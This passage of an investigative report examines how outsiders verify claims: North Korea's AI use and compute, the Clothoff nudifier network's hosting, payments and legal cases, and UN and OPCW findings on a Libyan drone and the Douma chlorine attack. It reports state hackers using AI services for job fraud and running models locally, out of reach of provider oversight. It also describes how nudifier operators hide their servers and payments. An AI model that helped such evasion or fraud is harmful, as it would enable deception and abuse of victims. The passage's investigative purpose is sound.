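The MSMT's estimate of the number of North Korean workers abroad ranges from 35,600 to 101,280, a factor of almost three, even though witnesses can see them. An estimate of chips inside North Korea would presumably be less certain.

### What AI companies can see

A North Korean who uses ChatGPT or Claude leaves records with an American company, and the government in Pyongyang cannot withhold them. The company can examine sign-up details, payments, network addresses and the user's requests.

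OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it had banned accounts linked to North Korea, according to Exame. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people linked to the country had used its AI model, Claude, in a scheme to fraudulently get remote jobs at American technology companies. Anthropic blocked the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities. Kim Sang-bae writes in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the workers used AI to write code, disguise their identities and complete technical assignments.

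Outsiders can't see the account records, so they largely have to trust the company on who was behind an account. Other evidence, such as file metadata, is easier to check. In October 2026, Microsoft reported that a North Korean hacking group it calls Onyx Sleet had made more than 100 PDF files to trick South Koreans, with details tailored to each target. Creation times in the files' metadata showed that the group had produced dozens within a few minutes. Microsoft concluded that the group had very likely used an AI platform, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*.

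Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can insert names into a template just as fast. The evidence is much stronger if the text also differs substantially between targets. Anyone with copies of the files can check both the times and the text.

Showing that the hackers work for North Korea is a separate problem, and outsiders can usually check less of the evidence for it. 세계일보's *北 해킹조직. AI 활용 정착 단계…사이버공격 역량 확대* reports that the newspaper of a pro-Pyongyang association in Japan dismissed the FBI's attribution of one large cryptocurrency theft to North Korea as a political judgment without enough technical proof. The newspaper has an obvious interest in denying this, but readers often have to take such attributions on trust because investigators avoid publishing details that would help hackers hide.

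AI companies also see only activity on their own services. In August 2026, the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's main intelligence agency, had assembled programs for running AI models on its own servers. 24 Канал's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*, which cites Reuters, explains that the group can use these models to search stolen documents without contacting an outside service. The models' developers can't block this use. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean that fewer North Koreans use AI or that more of them run models themselves.

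These records all concern the use of AI, not its development. A fraudster in a remote job needs only a laptop and an internet connection, since Claude runs on computers outside North Korea. Kimsuky controls its own servers, but they could be in another country, and running a trained model takes far less compute than training one. According to Jung (2025), in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, a February 2025 video showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University using a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing". This shows that they were studying ChatGPT, but not that they had an account or a comparable model of their own.

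### How much compute North Korea has

No one outside North Korea has published a reliable count of its AI chips. Kim Sang-bae writes that the country lacks advanced chips and has too little data and electricity to develop the strongest models. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) also finds that its closed computer network limits training data. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes 38 North on the country's lack of large data centers. These assessments are consistent with the papers, but they don't rule out a small cluster of modern chips.

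A small cluster could matter because 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a year at the speed assumed earlier. They would draw about 1.3 megawatts, well below the size at which satellite images become useful. The 125 servers would cost about $43 million at the lower price in the Thai calculation. Hackers linked to North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *North Korea has stolen billions in cryptocurrency and tech firm salaries*, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Getting the chips and running them without interruption for a year would be harder. No public evidence points to such a cluster, but research papers and account bans would probably look the same if one existed.

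North Korean researchers may also use compute in other countries, as Chinese developers have done in Malaysia. 38 North raised this possibility in its first study and noted that cloud services offer access to A100s and H100s. The head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said in 2025 that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Any who trained a model there would be using their hosts' chips. He also called sanctions a significant obstacle, though the government has an interest in blaming them.

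## Clothoff: identifying who runs an AI service hosted out of reach

Clothoff is an online service that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Such services, known as nudifiers, mostly target women, and schoolchildren have used them on classmates. Unlike a hidden cluster in Pyongyang, Clothoff must deal with outsiders because it needs customers. It has to have a web address, take payments and advertise, which all leave records with companies in other countries.

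Investigators have to establish what Clothoff does, where its servers are and who controls it. They have shown fairly firmly what it does, but they have published little about where its servers are, and their claims about who controls it remain allegations.

### Testing the service from outside

Anyone with an internet connection can find out what an online service does by using it. A tester opens an account, uploads a photo, and saves the result with the time, the web address and a screen recording. A colleague repeats the test from another country, because a site can treat visitors differently by location. The host state has no part in the test and may not know about it. The photo must show an adult who has agreed to the test, and the tester needs legal advice, since some countries restrict making fake nude images at all.

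A test can also check the operator's claims about the service. Clothoff told Fox News that it blocks attempts to make images of "minors or non-consenting individuals" and that producing child sexual abuse material with it is "technically impossible", according to Indicator, a news site about digital deception. The consent claim is easy to check because a photo doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. If Clothoff produces an image without asking for proof of consent, it doesn't check consent.

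Testers can't check the claim about minors in the same way, because making the image would be a crime. The evidence has to come from victims and the police. A 17-year-old in New Jersey has sued over a fake nude that she says a classmate made with Clothoff in 2023 from an Instagram photo of her at the beach. She also alleges in her civil complaint that people used the service on 21 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain, according to New Jersey 101.5. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already reported a Spanish police investigation into images of underage girls that Clothoff generated.

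One forbidden image is enough to disprove "technically impossible", but a series of refusals doesn't prove it. Suppose that a filter lets through 5% of forbidden requests. The chance that it blocks 20 in a row is still

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

Working out which service made a particular image is harder. David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, called it "almost impossible" in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The best evidence is usually on the phone or in the payment receipts of the person who made the image. Users are also easier to reach than operators. A juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 boys and girls to a year's probation for making images of classmates, but Fortune (2024) found that the tool they had used was still easily accessible. In New Jersey, the victim first sued users, and her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people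 in such cases invoke their right not to incriminate themselves.

### Where the servers are

Every server on the internet has a numerical address, and public databases show which company holds a block of addresses and roughly where it uses them. That is often enough to identify an ordinary website's hosting company, but nudifiers usually put an intermediary between the visitor and the server. Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and shields them from attacks, receives the visitor's request on one of its own machines and passes it to the real server, so the visitor sees only Cloudflare's address. Of 181 nudifier sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), 104 were behind Cloudflare and another 28 behind Vercel, a hosting company.

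Timing the reply, as in the location checks for chips, doesn't get around this, because a tester in Rome who gets an answer in 3 milliseconds has measured the distance to a Cloudflare machine near Rome.

Old records can help because an operator may have connected a site directly to its server before adding the intermediary. Bellingcat used RiskIQ to look up where Clothoff's web addresses had pointed. It found a dedicated server, meaning one rented by a single customer, with 35 domains that included the names Clothoff, Undress and similar services. Most had first pointed there on the same two dates in 2023. A shared server is weak evidence of a common operator when it hosts thousands of unrelated sites, but much stronger evidence when it hosts 35 sites that nearly all sell the same thing.

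This evidence is more useful for identifying who runs the sites than for locating the AI. Bellingcat didn't report which country the server was in, and the server that hosts a website need not be the one that generates the images. A site can send each photo to rented chips in another country and return the result to the customer. Hosting records also go out of date. MrDeepFakes, once the best-known marketplace for fake pornography, changed hosts, according to Bellingcat's *Faking It* (2025).

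The New Jersey complaint alleges that several other nudifiers use Clothoff's API, a connection that lets one program use another. If so, a single system may be producing images for sites with different names, hosts and perhaps owners, and removing one of these sites would leave that system running.

### Who controls it

Bellingcat began by examining the websites. Clothoff, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes each had many copies under different domain endings, such as .io and .vip. The layouts were nearly identical, some Undress addresses redirected visitors to Clothoff, and one Nudify site had an Undress banner. Domain registration records, known as WHOIS, can identify a site's owner, but owners can pay to keep their details private. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the owners of 80% of the 181 domains it examined had done so.

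Its researchers therefore looked for signs of common ownership. They compared favicons, the small icons that appear in a browser tab, and found at least 12 groups of sites with identical ones. They also matched shared network addresses and support emails. An identical icon is weak evidence, since anybody can copy an image along with the rest of a site. Bellingcat found such a copy on the dedicated server, where the operators had cloned an unrelated AI writing service to disguise payments. A redirect is stronger evidence, because only someone who controls a domain can send its visitors elsewhere.

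The company named on a website may not run it. Clothoff's main site listed BS Europe OÜ, an Estonian company, and Bellingcat found its owner, Serhii Cheromush, through the Estonian register. He didn't respond before publication. A year later he wrote that the site used his company's name without permission and that the company had never owned the site or taken money from its users. He also said he had helped The Guardian identify the people behind the service. Cheromush has an interest in denying involvement, but the register proves only that his company exists, and an operator can put any company's name on a site.

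An AI blog's interview with "Clothoff's CEO" was even less reliable. The supposed chief executive's portrait appeared to be AI-generated, and the blog's owner admitted that his staff had dealt with the interviewee only by email.

### Following the payments

Payments are harder to fake because the operators need to receive the money. Most payment companies ban services like Clothoff, so it used salespeople, called dealers, to send buyers links to accounts that seemed to sell something else. On G2A, a marketplace for video games, customers bought a game key and received Clothoff credits. One shop was disguised as a computer repair business.

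The G2A sellers had to list a company. One of the companies was Aurora Borealis, registered in Delaware, whose chief executive was Vitalii Ionov, a Russian living in Valencia. The other was Battlekeys Limited in New Zealand, where the company register listed Ionov as holding 96 of its 100 shares as of 2023. Bellingcat also found that Clothoff and DrawNudes sent buyers to the same Coinbase cryptocurrency account, called "ClothOffAI".

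The shared account is the best public evidence that the two services were connected, because whoever controls it can take the money from both. The G2A accounts suggest only that companies Ionov led received payments for Clothoff, so he could be an owner or a contractor who processes payments for a fee. Bellingcat wrote that he "may be" behind the network, and he did not reply to its questions.

The Guardian published an investigation six days after Bellingcat's. It traced payments to Texture Oasis, a London company that claimed to sell products for architectural design, and linked Clothoff to Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, a brother and sister in Belarus. Babichau denied any connection. The New Jersey complaint now names both siblings and a British Virgin Islands company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., as the developers and operators of the service.

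The two investigations named different people, but both could be right, since one person can run a service while another collects its money. Without bank records, outsiders can't tell which of them had the final say. Tracing payments will probably get harder. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found "pay by card" buttons for payments that settle in cryptocurrency, so a bank may see only a purchase from a crypto company. If a seller reuses a cryptocurrency address, investigators can trace its payments in the public record of transactions, but some sites create a new address for every payment.

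### App stores and leaked files

Apple and Google require developers to register before they can offer an app, so a listing can lead to a company. CrushAI, a similar service, appeared in both stores as a chat app for "emotional support". Meta sued a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline HK Limited, which it said was behind CrushAI, and Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) found two more companies there with links to it. However, a developer account may belong to a shell company or to someone paid to lend their name. The listing can also disappear when a store removes an app, so an investigator should save it first. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudifiers in both stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

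Leaked files can show things these records don't, such as who gives the orders. In 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on internal documents from a former insider, which indicated that Clothoff had bought ten other nudifiers. But an insider may have a grudge, and may omit or alter documents. The best test is to compare the files with something the leaker couldn't have changed. For example, if a document records the purchase of a site, the hosting history should show the site moving soon after the recorded date. A file that passes several such checks deserves a good deal of trust on the points nobody can check, though not enough for a criminal conviction.

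### Getting the private records

Nearly every public trace has a fuller version in some company's files:

| Public trace | Private record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain with a hidden owner | Customer account and payment details | Registrar, most often the American company Namecheap |
| Cloudflare's network address | Address of the real server | Cloudflare |
| Seller or merchant account | Identity documents and the bank account that receives the money | PayPal, Stripe, Coinbase, G2A |
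| App listing | Developer's identity and bank details | Apple, Google |

Most of these companies are American, so a US prosecutor can get a court order at home. Investigators elsewhere can seek one from their own courts if the company does business in their country. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each member to let its authorities demand subscriber information from providers that offer services on its territory. Investigators generally need mutual legal assistance to get the contents of a server in another country.

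Article 32 of the convention makes two exceptions. Officials may look at publicly available data wherever it is stored, and they may access data in another member state if a person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. The committee that oversees the convention reads "publicly available" to include services that require registration, as long as anyone can register. Police can therefore open an account and test a service like Clothoff without asking the state that hosts it.

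Consent gives police less access. A customer can show them her own purchases, and a dealer can give them access to his own PayPal account. A former employee whose password still works probably can't consent to a search of the company's database, because he no longer has authority over it. Belarus is not a member of the convention, so the consent rule gives police no right to data stored there.

### Searching a server when nobody knows where it is

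If police obtain an administrator's password for a service behind Cloudflare, they may not know which government to ask for permission to log in, and the data may be spread over several countries. Since 2016, a US court rule has let judges approve a remote search of a computer when someone has used technology to conceal its location.

Supporters of such searches argue that requiring an unknown state's permission would protect anyone who hides a server well enough. No government has refused, because nobody knows which government to ask, and the victims may be in the country doing the search. Copying files intrudes much less than sending officers across a border. An early case raised these issues even though the server's location was known. In 2000, FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to a fake job interview in Seattle, recorded their passwords and copied files from their server in Russia.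 A US court accepted the evidence.

Russia's security service responded by charging one of the agents with a crime. Russia has also cited Article 32 as a reason for staying out of the Budapest Convention. Opponents say that a search takes place where the computer is, whether or not the police know the address, and that a state cannot protest against a search it never hears of. They add that if American police may search a server whose location they don't know, and it turns out to be in Minsk, then Belarusian police may do the same to one in New Jersey, perhaps to find a dissident. Such searches can also be large, as in 2015, when the FBI used a single warrant to search more than 8,000 computers, in 120 countries, that had visited a child-abuse site.

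The reciprocity argument is the strongest because it holds even if the police make no mistakes, but it is weaker against a narrow rule. Such a rule could let police search only when investigating serious crimes, only after trying the intermediary, and only to copy data. Once they learned which state the data was in, they would have to stop and notify that state. The US rule satisfies American law but doesn't determine what other states must accept.

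Clothoff is a poor case for a remote search. Cloudflare, if the service uses it, can disclose the real server's address, and payment companies can identify who received the money. Police should try both first, since a court order to an American company creates no dispute with Belarus. A remote search would make more sense for a service with its own servers, no intermediary in a cooperative country, and payments only in cryptocurrency.

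### Payment cut-offs

After Bellingcat contacted the companies involved, G2A suspended the sellers, the gaming site Skinsback closed Clothoff's account, and accounts at PayPal, Stripe and Patreon stopped working. Dealers had set up each account with little effort, and Clothoff was rotating its payment options and hiring more dealers. Losing these sellers and accounts probably raised Clothoff's costs and drove away some customers, but did not shut the service down.

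Clothoff's main domain still had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator. That figure excludes copies of the site at other addresses and the Telegram bots, so the service's total audience was probably larger.

### Blocking and lawsuits

That same month Italy's data protection authority ordered Clothoff's operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. A regulator can find that a service breaks the law without knowing who owns the company behind it, which makes this faster than a criminal case. But the authority can't enforce the order in the Caribbean or in Minsk, so the order works only if the operator complies or others block access. The October traffic figure doesn't show whether it worked, because the figure is a worldwide total for the month in which the order was issued.

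The San Francisco City Attorney's office sued the operators of 16 similar sites in August 2024, and the case has since grown to 22 sites. The second amended complaint names five companies and five people, plus unidentified defendants. Two of the companies, Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, also appear in Bellingcat's investigation, and older copies of at least three Clothoff sites listed Itai Tech as their owner.

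In the first judgment, in June 2025, Briver LLC agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Mantzarlis reported that by February 2026 the office had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and settled with two. The office expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond, against Itai Tech and two Estonian companies. Eleven sites had closed, "at least in California", as Chiu put it.

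Fortune explains that the city could use a default judgment to get orders against registrars, hosts and payment companies, which could close a site even if its owner never comes to court. The judgment is less useful as evidence of who ran the site, because nobody has contested the claim. If an operator had used an innocent company's name, as Cheromush says happened to his company, the innocent company could lose by default.

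The New Jersey suit faces the same difficulty at an earlier stage. A US court can't do much until the plaintiff has served the defendants, and Indicator says their location is probably the biggest obstacle. If the case proceeds, her lawyers could demand documents about the network, including any that show which sites use Clothoff's API.

More than half of the visits to the ten largest nudifiers came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from search engines, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Removing the sites from search results would therefore affect a large minority of visitors, while blocking their addresses would affect nearly everyone until the operators set up new ones. Registrars and Cloudflare could act against many sites at once, but the institute warns that operators can move quickly to other providers, so a company acting alone would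 mostly lose customers to its competitors.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Like the rest of the Act, the ban has little force against an operator abroad who ignores it. It may have more effect on the companies that nudifiers depend on, such as payment companies and hosts, which can no longer say that EU law is unclear if they keep serving Clothoff in Europe.

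## Libya and Syria: official findings made without the government's help

An international body that accuses a government has to publish a conclusion, whereas the people who investigated Clothoff could publish a suspicion and leave a court to settle it. The accused government will usually dispute the conclusion. In 2021 a panel of UN experts told the Security Council that Turkey had sent drones capable of attacking on their own to Libya's civil war. In 2023 chemical weapons inspectors concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma. Both bodies worked with little or no help from the governments that held much of the evidence. The Syrian case did not involve AI, but it shows much better how to prove a disputed claim.

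### Two sentences about a drone

The UN Security Council has banned arms transfers to Libya since 2011, and a panel of experts reports on violations. In 2020 the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which Turkey armed, was fighting forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander in the east. The Tripoli government began an offensive that March. According to the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), drones then attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops.

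The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's forces. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a drone that flies into its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator.

Neither sentence identifies a place, a victim or a particular attack. The word "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have done the hunting, and "remotely engaged" could describe an operator watching a screen. "Programmed to" describes what the drones could do and doesn't establish that any of them did it.

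The two sentences come from a background section on how foreign weapons had changed the war. A footnote lists the section's sources together, including confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, published articles and social media commentary. The panel's formal finding about the Kargu-2, in a table of arms transfers, is that Turkey was responsible for sending the drone to Libya. The table lists May 27, 2020, as the date the panel identified the transfer, two months after the offensive began.

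News coverage presented the incident as a possible first in warfare. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) reported that it would be the debut of "killer robots" if confirmed. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* raised the possibility of deaths in its headline. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) was more careful and noted that the panel had not mentioned any casualties. The researcher Zachary Kallenborn, quoted by KPBS (2021), was also careful, writing that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case.

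The panel's two sentences do not establish that a Kargu-2 killed someone or that it chose the target itself, and Kallenborn's "if" covers both claims. Accounts of the passage can easily drop this qualification. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, includes the passage in its online casebook under the title *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### What wreckage can show

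Live Science reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya. Wreckage is good evidence that a weapon was present, because an expert can recognize the model from its parts, and a photograph with identifiable surroundings shows where it fell. Based on images of wreckage, the panel was more than 80% confident that the Anka, a larger Turkish drone, was present. A photograph can come from another war, though, so for attacks on civilians the panel's rules require images from at least two unrelated sources.

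Wreckage is much less useful for showing how the drone attacked. The Kargu-2 can fly autonomously or under manual control, according to KPBS, and its parts are the same either way. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a drone was in autonomous mode. If both modes are equally likely to leave the wreck she finds, her estimate should still be 30% after she examines it.

The drone's memory, recordings from the operator's control station, or testimony from the operator would be better evidence. A recording of radio traffic would help less, because the absence of a control signal would not show whether the drone chose its own target or the operator chose it before losing contact.

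The panel may have had stronger evidence than it published. Its rules let it keep identifying information in secure UN archives when publication would endanger a source, and one of its confidential military sources could have seen the drones in use. But readers can't judge how reliable a confidential source is, and the simplest objection, that someone was flying the drones manually, remains unanswered.

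### Tracing a ship to Tripoli

The panel had much better evidence for some arms shipments, even though governments gave it little help. Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates either did not answer its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. From October 2019 to February 2020, the panel sent 91 letters to governments and received 55 replies. Libya did not answer any of the ten letters sent to it.

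One of the ships was the *Bana*, a Lebanese-flagged cargo vessel. It left the Turkish port of Mersin on January 24, 2020, declaring Gabes, Tunisia, as its destination. Three days later its transponder stopped transmitting for about 63 hours. When the signal returned, the *Bana* was sailing away from Libya. At its usual speed, the ship needed only about 30 hours to travel between the points where the signal stopped and resumed.

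The panel then obtained a receipt for fuel the ship had taken on in Tripoli on January 29. After the *Bana* reached Genoa, Italian authorities seized it and arrested the captain, and three crew members testified that it had carried tanks and rocket launchers to Tripoli with a Turkish naval escort. Crew photographs showed howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on deck and a frigate alongside.

These items are more reliable together than alone. Transponders fail, and sailors under investigation may shift the blame, but a faulty transponder would not explain the fuel receipt, and a lying sailor could not have produced the gap in the tracking data. None of the evidence came from the Libyan or Turkish governments.

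Another vessel, the *Ana*, switched off its transponder at an Istanbul berth in March 2020. Nine minutes later, a ship called *Pray* began broadcasting from the same berth, with a registration number that had never belonged to any vessel. It was the *Ana*, with a new name painted on its hull. As with the serial-number stickers in the Thai case, investigators had to identify the object itself instead of relying on its label.

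The panel treated a government's silence as a separate violation. A Security Council resolution had called on states to supply information, so the panel found Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates in breach of it for not doing so. The panel did not have to assume that a state that failed to answer had shipped weapons. This avoided the problem BIS faces when it lists a company because of a blocked inspection.

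### Two teams in Syria

The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, divided the work in Syria between two teams. The Fact-Finding Mission determined whether someone had used chemical weapons, and the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), which began work in 2019, tried to establish who had used them.

Syria let the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission into Douma in April 2018 but later refused to admit the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The IIT had samples that OPCW inspectors had collected at the site, so its success doesn't show that investigators can do without access altogether.

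The attack took place on the evening of April 7, 2018, during a government offensive to retake Douma from the armed group Jaysh al-Islam. Two yellow gas cylinders hit two apartment buildings. One cylinder broke open on a roof, and the chlorine killed 43 people in the building below. The other went through the roof of an empty building, came to rest on a bed and leaked slowly.

The IIT's report, published by the OPCW (2023), drew on more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. Investigators did not approach a witness if they had reasonable grounds to think that contact would endanger that person. They had reliable indications that people with knowledge of the attack, including medical staff, had been threatened, but they did not count this as evidence of who was responsible.

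### Chain of custody

A chain of custody records who has held a piece of evidence at every moment since its collection. It lets a laboratory rule out that someone swapped or altered a sample on the way, but it can't show what happened to the object before the inspector picked it up.

The Fact-Finding Mission visited the building with the rooftop cylinder 14 days after the attack and took 44 samples there. Four days later it took another 20 at the building with the bedroom cylinder. One sample was a piece of copper wire from a ceiling below the rooftop cylinder. It stayed at the OPCW laboratory from May 2018 until the IIT sent it to a forensic institute, which found corrosion of the kind that chlorine gas causes.

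Someone outside the OPCW collected another sample, a piece of concrete from the same building, on April 8, 2018, the day after the attack and almost two weeks before the inspectors reached the building. The early collection made the sample valuable, but its custody was harder to verify. The IIT reconstructed who had held it until an OPCW-approved laboratory received it in late July. The inspectors' own samples from the two buildings are therefore very important, because they also contained traces of chlorine gas.

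### Finding chlorine two weeks later

Chlorine gas disappears within hours because it reacts with almost everything around it. The reactions leave other chemicals in wood, concrete, paint and fabric, where laboratories can still find them weeks later.

The most useful chemicals were phenols, compounds to which chlorine attaches one atom at a time. Bleach can add up to three chlorine atoms. Adding a fourth requires something more reactive, such as concentrated chlorine gas, and the IIT found no scientific report of bleach doing so. Laboratories found the four-chlorine form in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and wall paint near the bedroom cylinder. Across the street from the first building, they found only the forms with one or two chlorine atoms. A comparison sample from 20 meters away had no reportable level of any of them. This pattern is expected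 if a cylinder on the roof released the gas.

A laboratory also exposed pieces of the collected wood to fresh chlorine. Wood that had already absorbed a lot of gas had less material left to react, so it changed less. The pieces from floor level had received the highest doses and those from about 2 meters up had received less, which fits chlorine because it is 2.5 times as heavy as air.

Two pieces of conifer wood, from a water-tank support and the bed, contained a pair of chemicals that chlorine gas produces together. Scientists did not generally know about this pair before the Douma investigation, so a forger in April 2018 would have had to fake a marker that nobody was yet looking for. Because the marker was newly discovered, investigators have little experience of when it might mislead them, so it is best treated as support for the phenol results.

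### Testing the claim that someone staged the attack

Syria and Russia maintained that armed groups and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, had staged the attack with Western support. The IIT broke this claim into specific possibilities and checked for the evidence each would have left.

| Rival explanation | What it should have left | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spread bleach | Phenols with up to three chlorine atoms, wherever the liquid went | Phenols with four, and lower levels farther from the cylinder |
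| The chemicals came from an old pesticide | Mostly a five-chlorine phenol, with a little of the four-chlorine form | The four-chlorine form alone |
| Someone placed the cylinder on the roof by hand | Little impact damage | The grid of a metal mesh pressed into the cylinder, and a valve that had broken off |
| An explosion made the hole in the roof | Fuse parts and fragment marks spreading from the hole | No fuse parts, and marks that did not fit an explosion there |
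| Someone brought in bodies from elsewhere | Injuries from bombing or signs of earlier death | No visible injuries of that kind, and stiffness that put the deaths within the previous 9 to 16 hours |

The evidence against bleach is the strongest because it covers both the type of chemical and its distribution. Someone staging the attack would have had to apply bleach at different strengths in different rooms without knowing which objects the inspectors would pick. Mixing bleach with acid could have produced the markers in the conifer wood, but the IIT's chemist judged that this would have taken several steps for each large piece and would not have made enough gas to match the results.

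The evidence about the bodies is weaker. It suggests that the victims did not die in the bombing or much earlier, but doesn't show where they died. To determine where, the IIT relied on witnesses and two computer models of how the gas spread. In the models, chlorine on the second floor reached a fatal level within 60 seconds.

Someone also rotated the rooftop cylinder and removed part of its metal frame between April 8 and April 21, before the inspectors arrived. Jaysh al-Islam controlled the area until April 8 and pro-government forces took over afterward, so either side could have tampered with it. The IIT called the changes immaterial to its overall analysis. That seems right for the chemistry, because turning a cylinder would not put chlorine into a basement beam. The changes matter more for reconstructing how the cylinder landed, but the investigators could use photographs from the morning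 after the attack for that.

### From the cylinder to the helicopter

The presence of chlorine did not identify who had dropped the cylinders, so the IIT first examined the metal frames around them. Each frame had wheels, which would help a crew roll it through an aircraft, and three fins; a fourth, on the underside, would have scraped the cabin floor. The lifting lugs faced the wrong way for hanging the weapon under a wing. Similar frames and parts had appeared at three earlier chlorine attacks, in Kafr Zeita, Ltamenah and Saraqib. The documented pattern was for crews to drop such weapons from helicopters.

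The IIT then looked for the aircraft. Satellite images showed helicopters at Dumayr airbase, about 32 kilometers from Douma, soon after the offensive began in February. Flight observers recorded 28 helicopter take-offs there on April 6, when heavy bombing resumed after a ten-day pause. Several independent sources told the team that these helicopters took orders from the commander of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. Two outside institutions drop-tested cylinders, and experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories.

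The IIT concluded that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter from Dumayr, operating under the Tiger Forces, had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. It relied more on confidential sources to identify the unit than to identify the gas. Other laboratories could check the chemical reasoning, but outsiders can't question the people who described the chain of command.

### Syria's and Russia's other objections

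Syria and Russia also argued that the government had no motive for a chemical attack because it was already winning. That argument is reasonable, but Jaysh al-Islam agreed to surrender the morning after the attack. People with knowledge of the negotiations told the IIT that the attack's effect on civilians had played a key role in the decision.

Syria suspected that the armed group had made chemical weapons in a Douma warehouse. The Fact-Finding Mission went there at the government's request and found chemicals for making explosives, but no sign of chemical weapons production.

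Russia argued that it had no duty to help the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) because the OPCW's member states had exceeded their powers when they voted to create it. Even if correct, that argument would affect the team's legal authority, not the accuracy of its chemical results. Russia's reply to the IIT's request for information contained no supporting evidence.

Syria said in 2018 that it had moved the cylinders to a secure location for its own investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that an airstrike the month before had destroyed them, and it never shared the results of its investigation. Without the cylinders, the IIT's munitions specialists had to work from photographs, measurements and smaller parts that the Fact-Finding Mission had collected. Syria also lost its best chance to refute the finding, which would have been an independent examination of the cylinders.

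### Reasonable grounds and reasonable doubt

The IIT found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible. This standard requires a sufficient and reliable body of information that supports the conclusion. It is lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which requires ruling out every other reasonable explanation.

The lower standard suits the IIT's task because the team has no power to assign individual criminal responsibility or to make a final finding that Syria broke the treaty. Its findings go to OPCW member states and the UN, and its evidence goes to a UN body that prepares files for courts. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* describes how the OPCW's head presented the finding to the Security Council. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a particular pilot would still need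 evidence that he flew the helicopter and knew what it carried.

The Libya panel was less clear about its standard of proof. Its rules for investigating abuses require reasonable grounds to believe that an incident happened as described, but the next sentence gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt". A reader can't tell which standard the panel applied, and therefore how certain its findings are.

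### Why ten reports can count as one

Several sources strengthen a finding only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that an investigator starts with even odds on a claim, and each source is four times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources give odds of

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

or about 98%. If ten articles all repeat one original source, they count as a single source, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

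The Kargu-2 coverage was close to this second situation. Al-Monitor, KPBS, Live Science and The New York Times all relied on the same few lines by the UN panel. Their reports made the story seem well established but added little or no evidence that a drone had chosen its own target.

The OPCW (2023) based its Douma conclusion on several corroborated analyses that converged. Its Investigation and Identification Team took steps to keep these analyses separate. The team's toxicologist had played no part in earlier assessments and received anonymized accounts from 55 people. Two groups built the gas models independently, and one of the three munitions specialists worked apart from the others.

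The three munitions specialists were not fully independent of one another, since they all studied photographs of the same two scenes. If someone had arranged the cylinders before the first photograph, all three could have made the same mistake, and adding a fourth specialist would not have helped much. The chemical results were more valuable because moving a cylinder would not have changed them.

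### After the Syrian government fell

The government that had refused the IIT access fell in December 2024, so investigators can now, in principle, check the 2023 finding against the Syrian military's own records and question people who had been afraid to talk. A flight log or an order from Dumayr would be the most useful discovery, because the IIT relied so heavily on confidential sources to identify the unit. Access to Douma itself is less valuable than it would have been in 2019, because the cylinders are gone and many people have entered the buildings since the attack.

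### What carries over to AI

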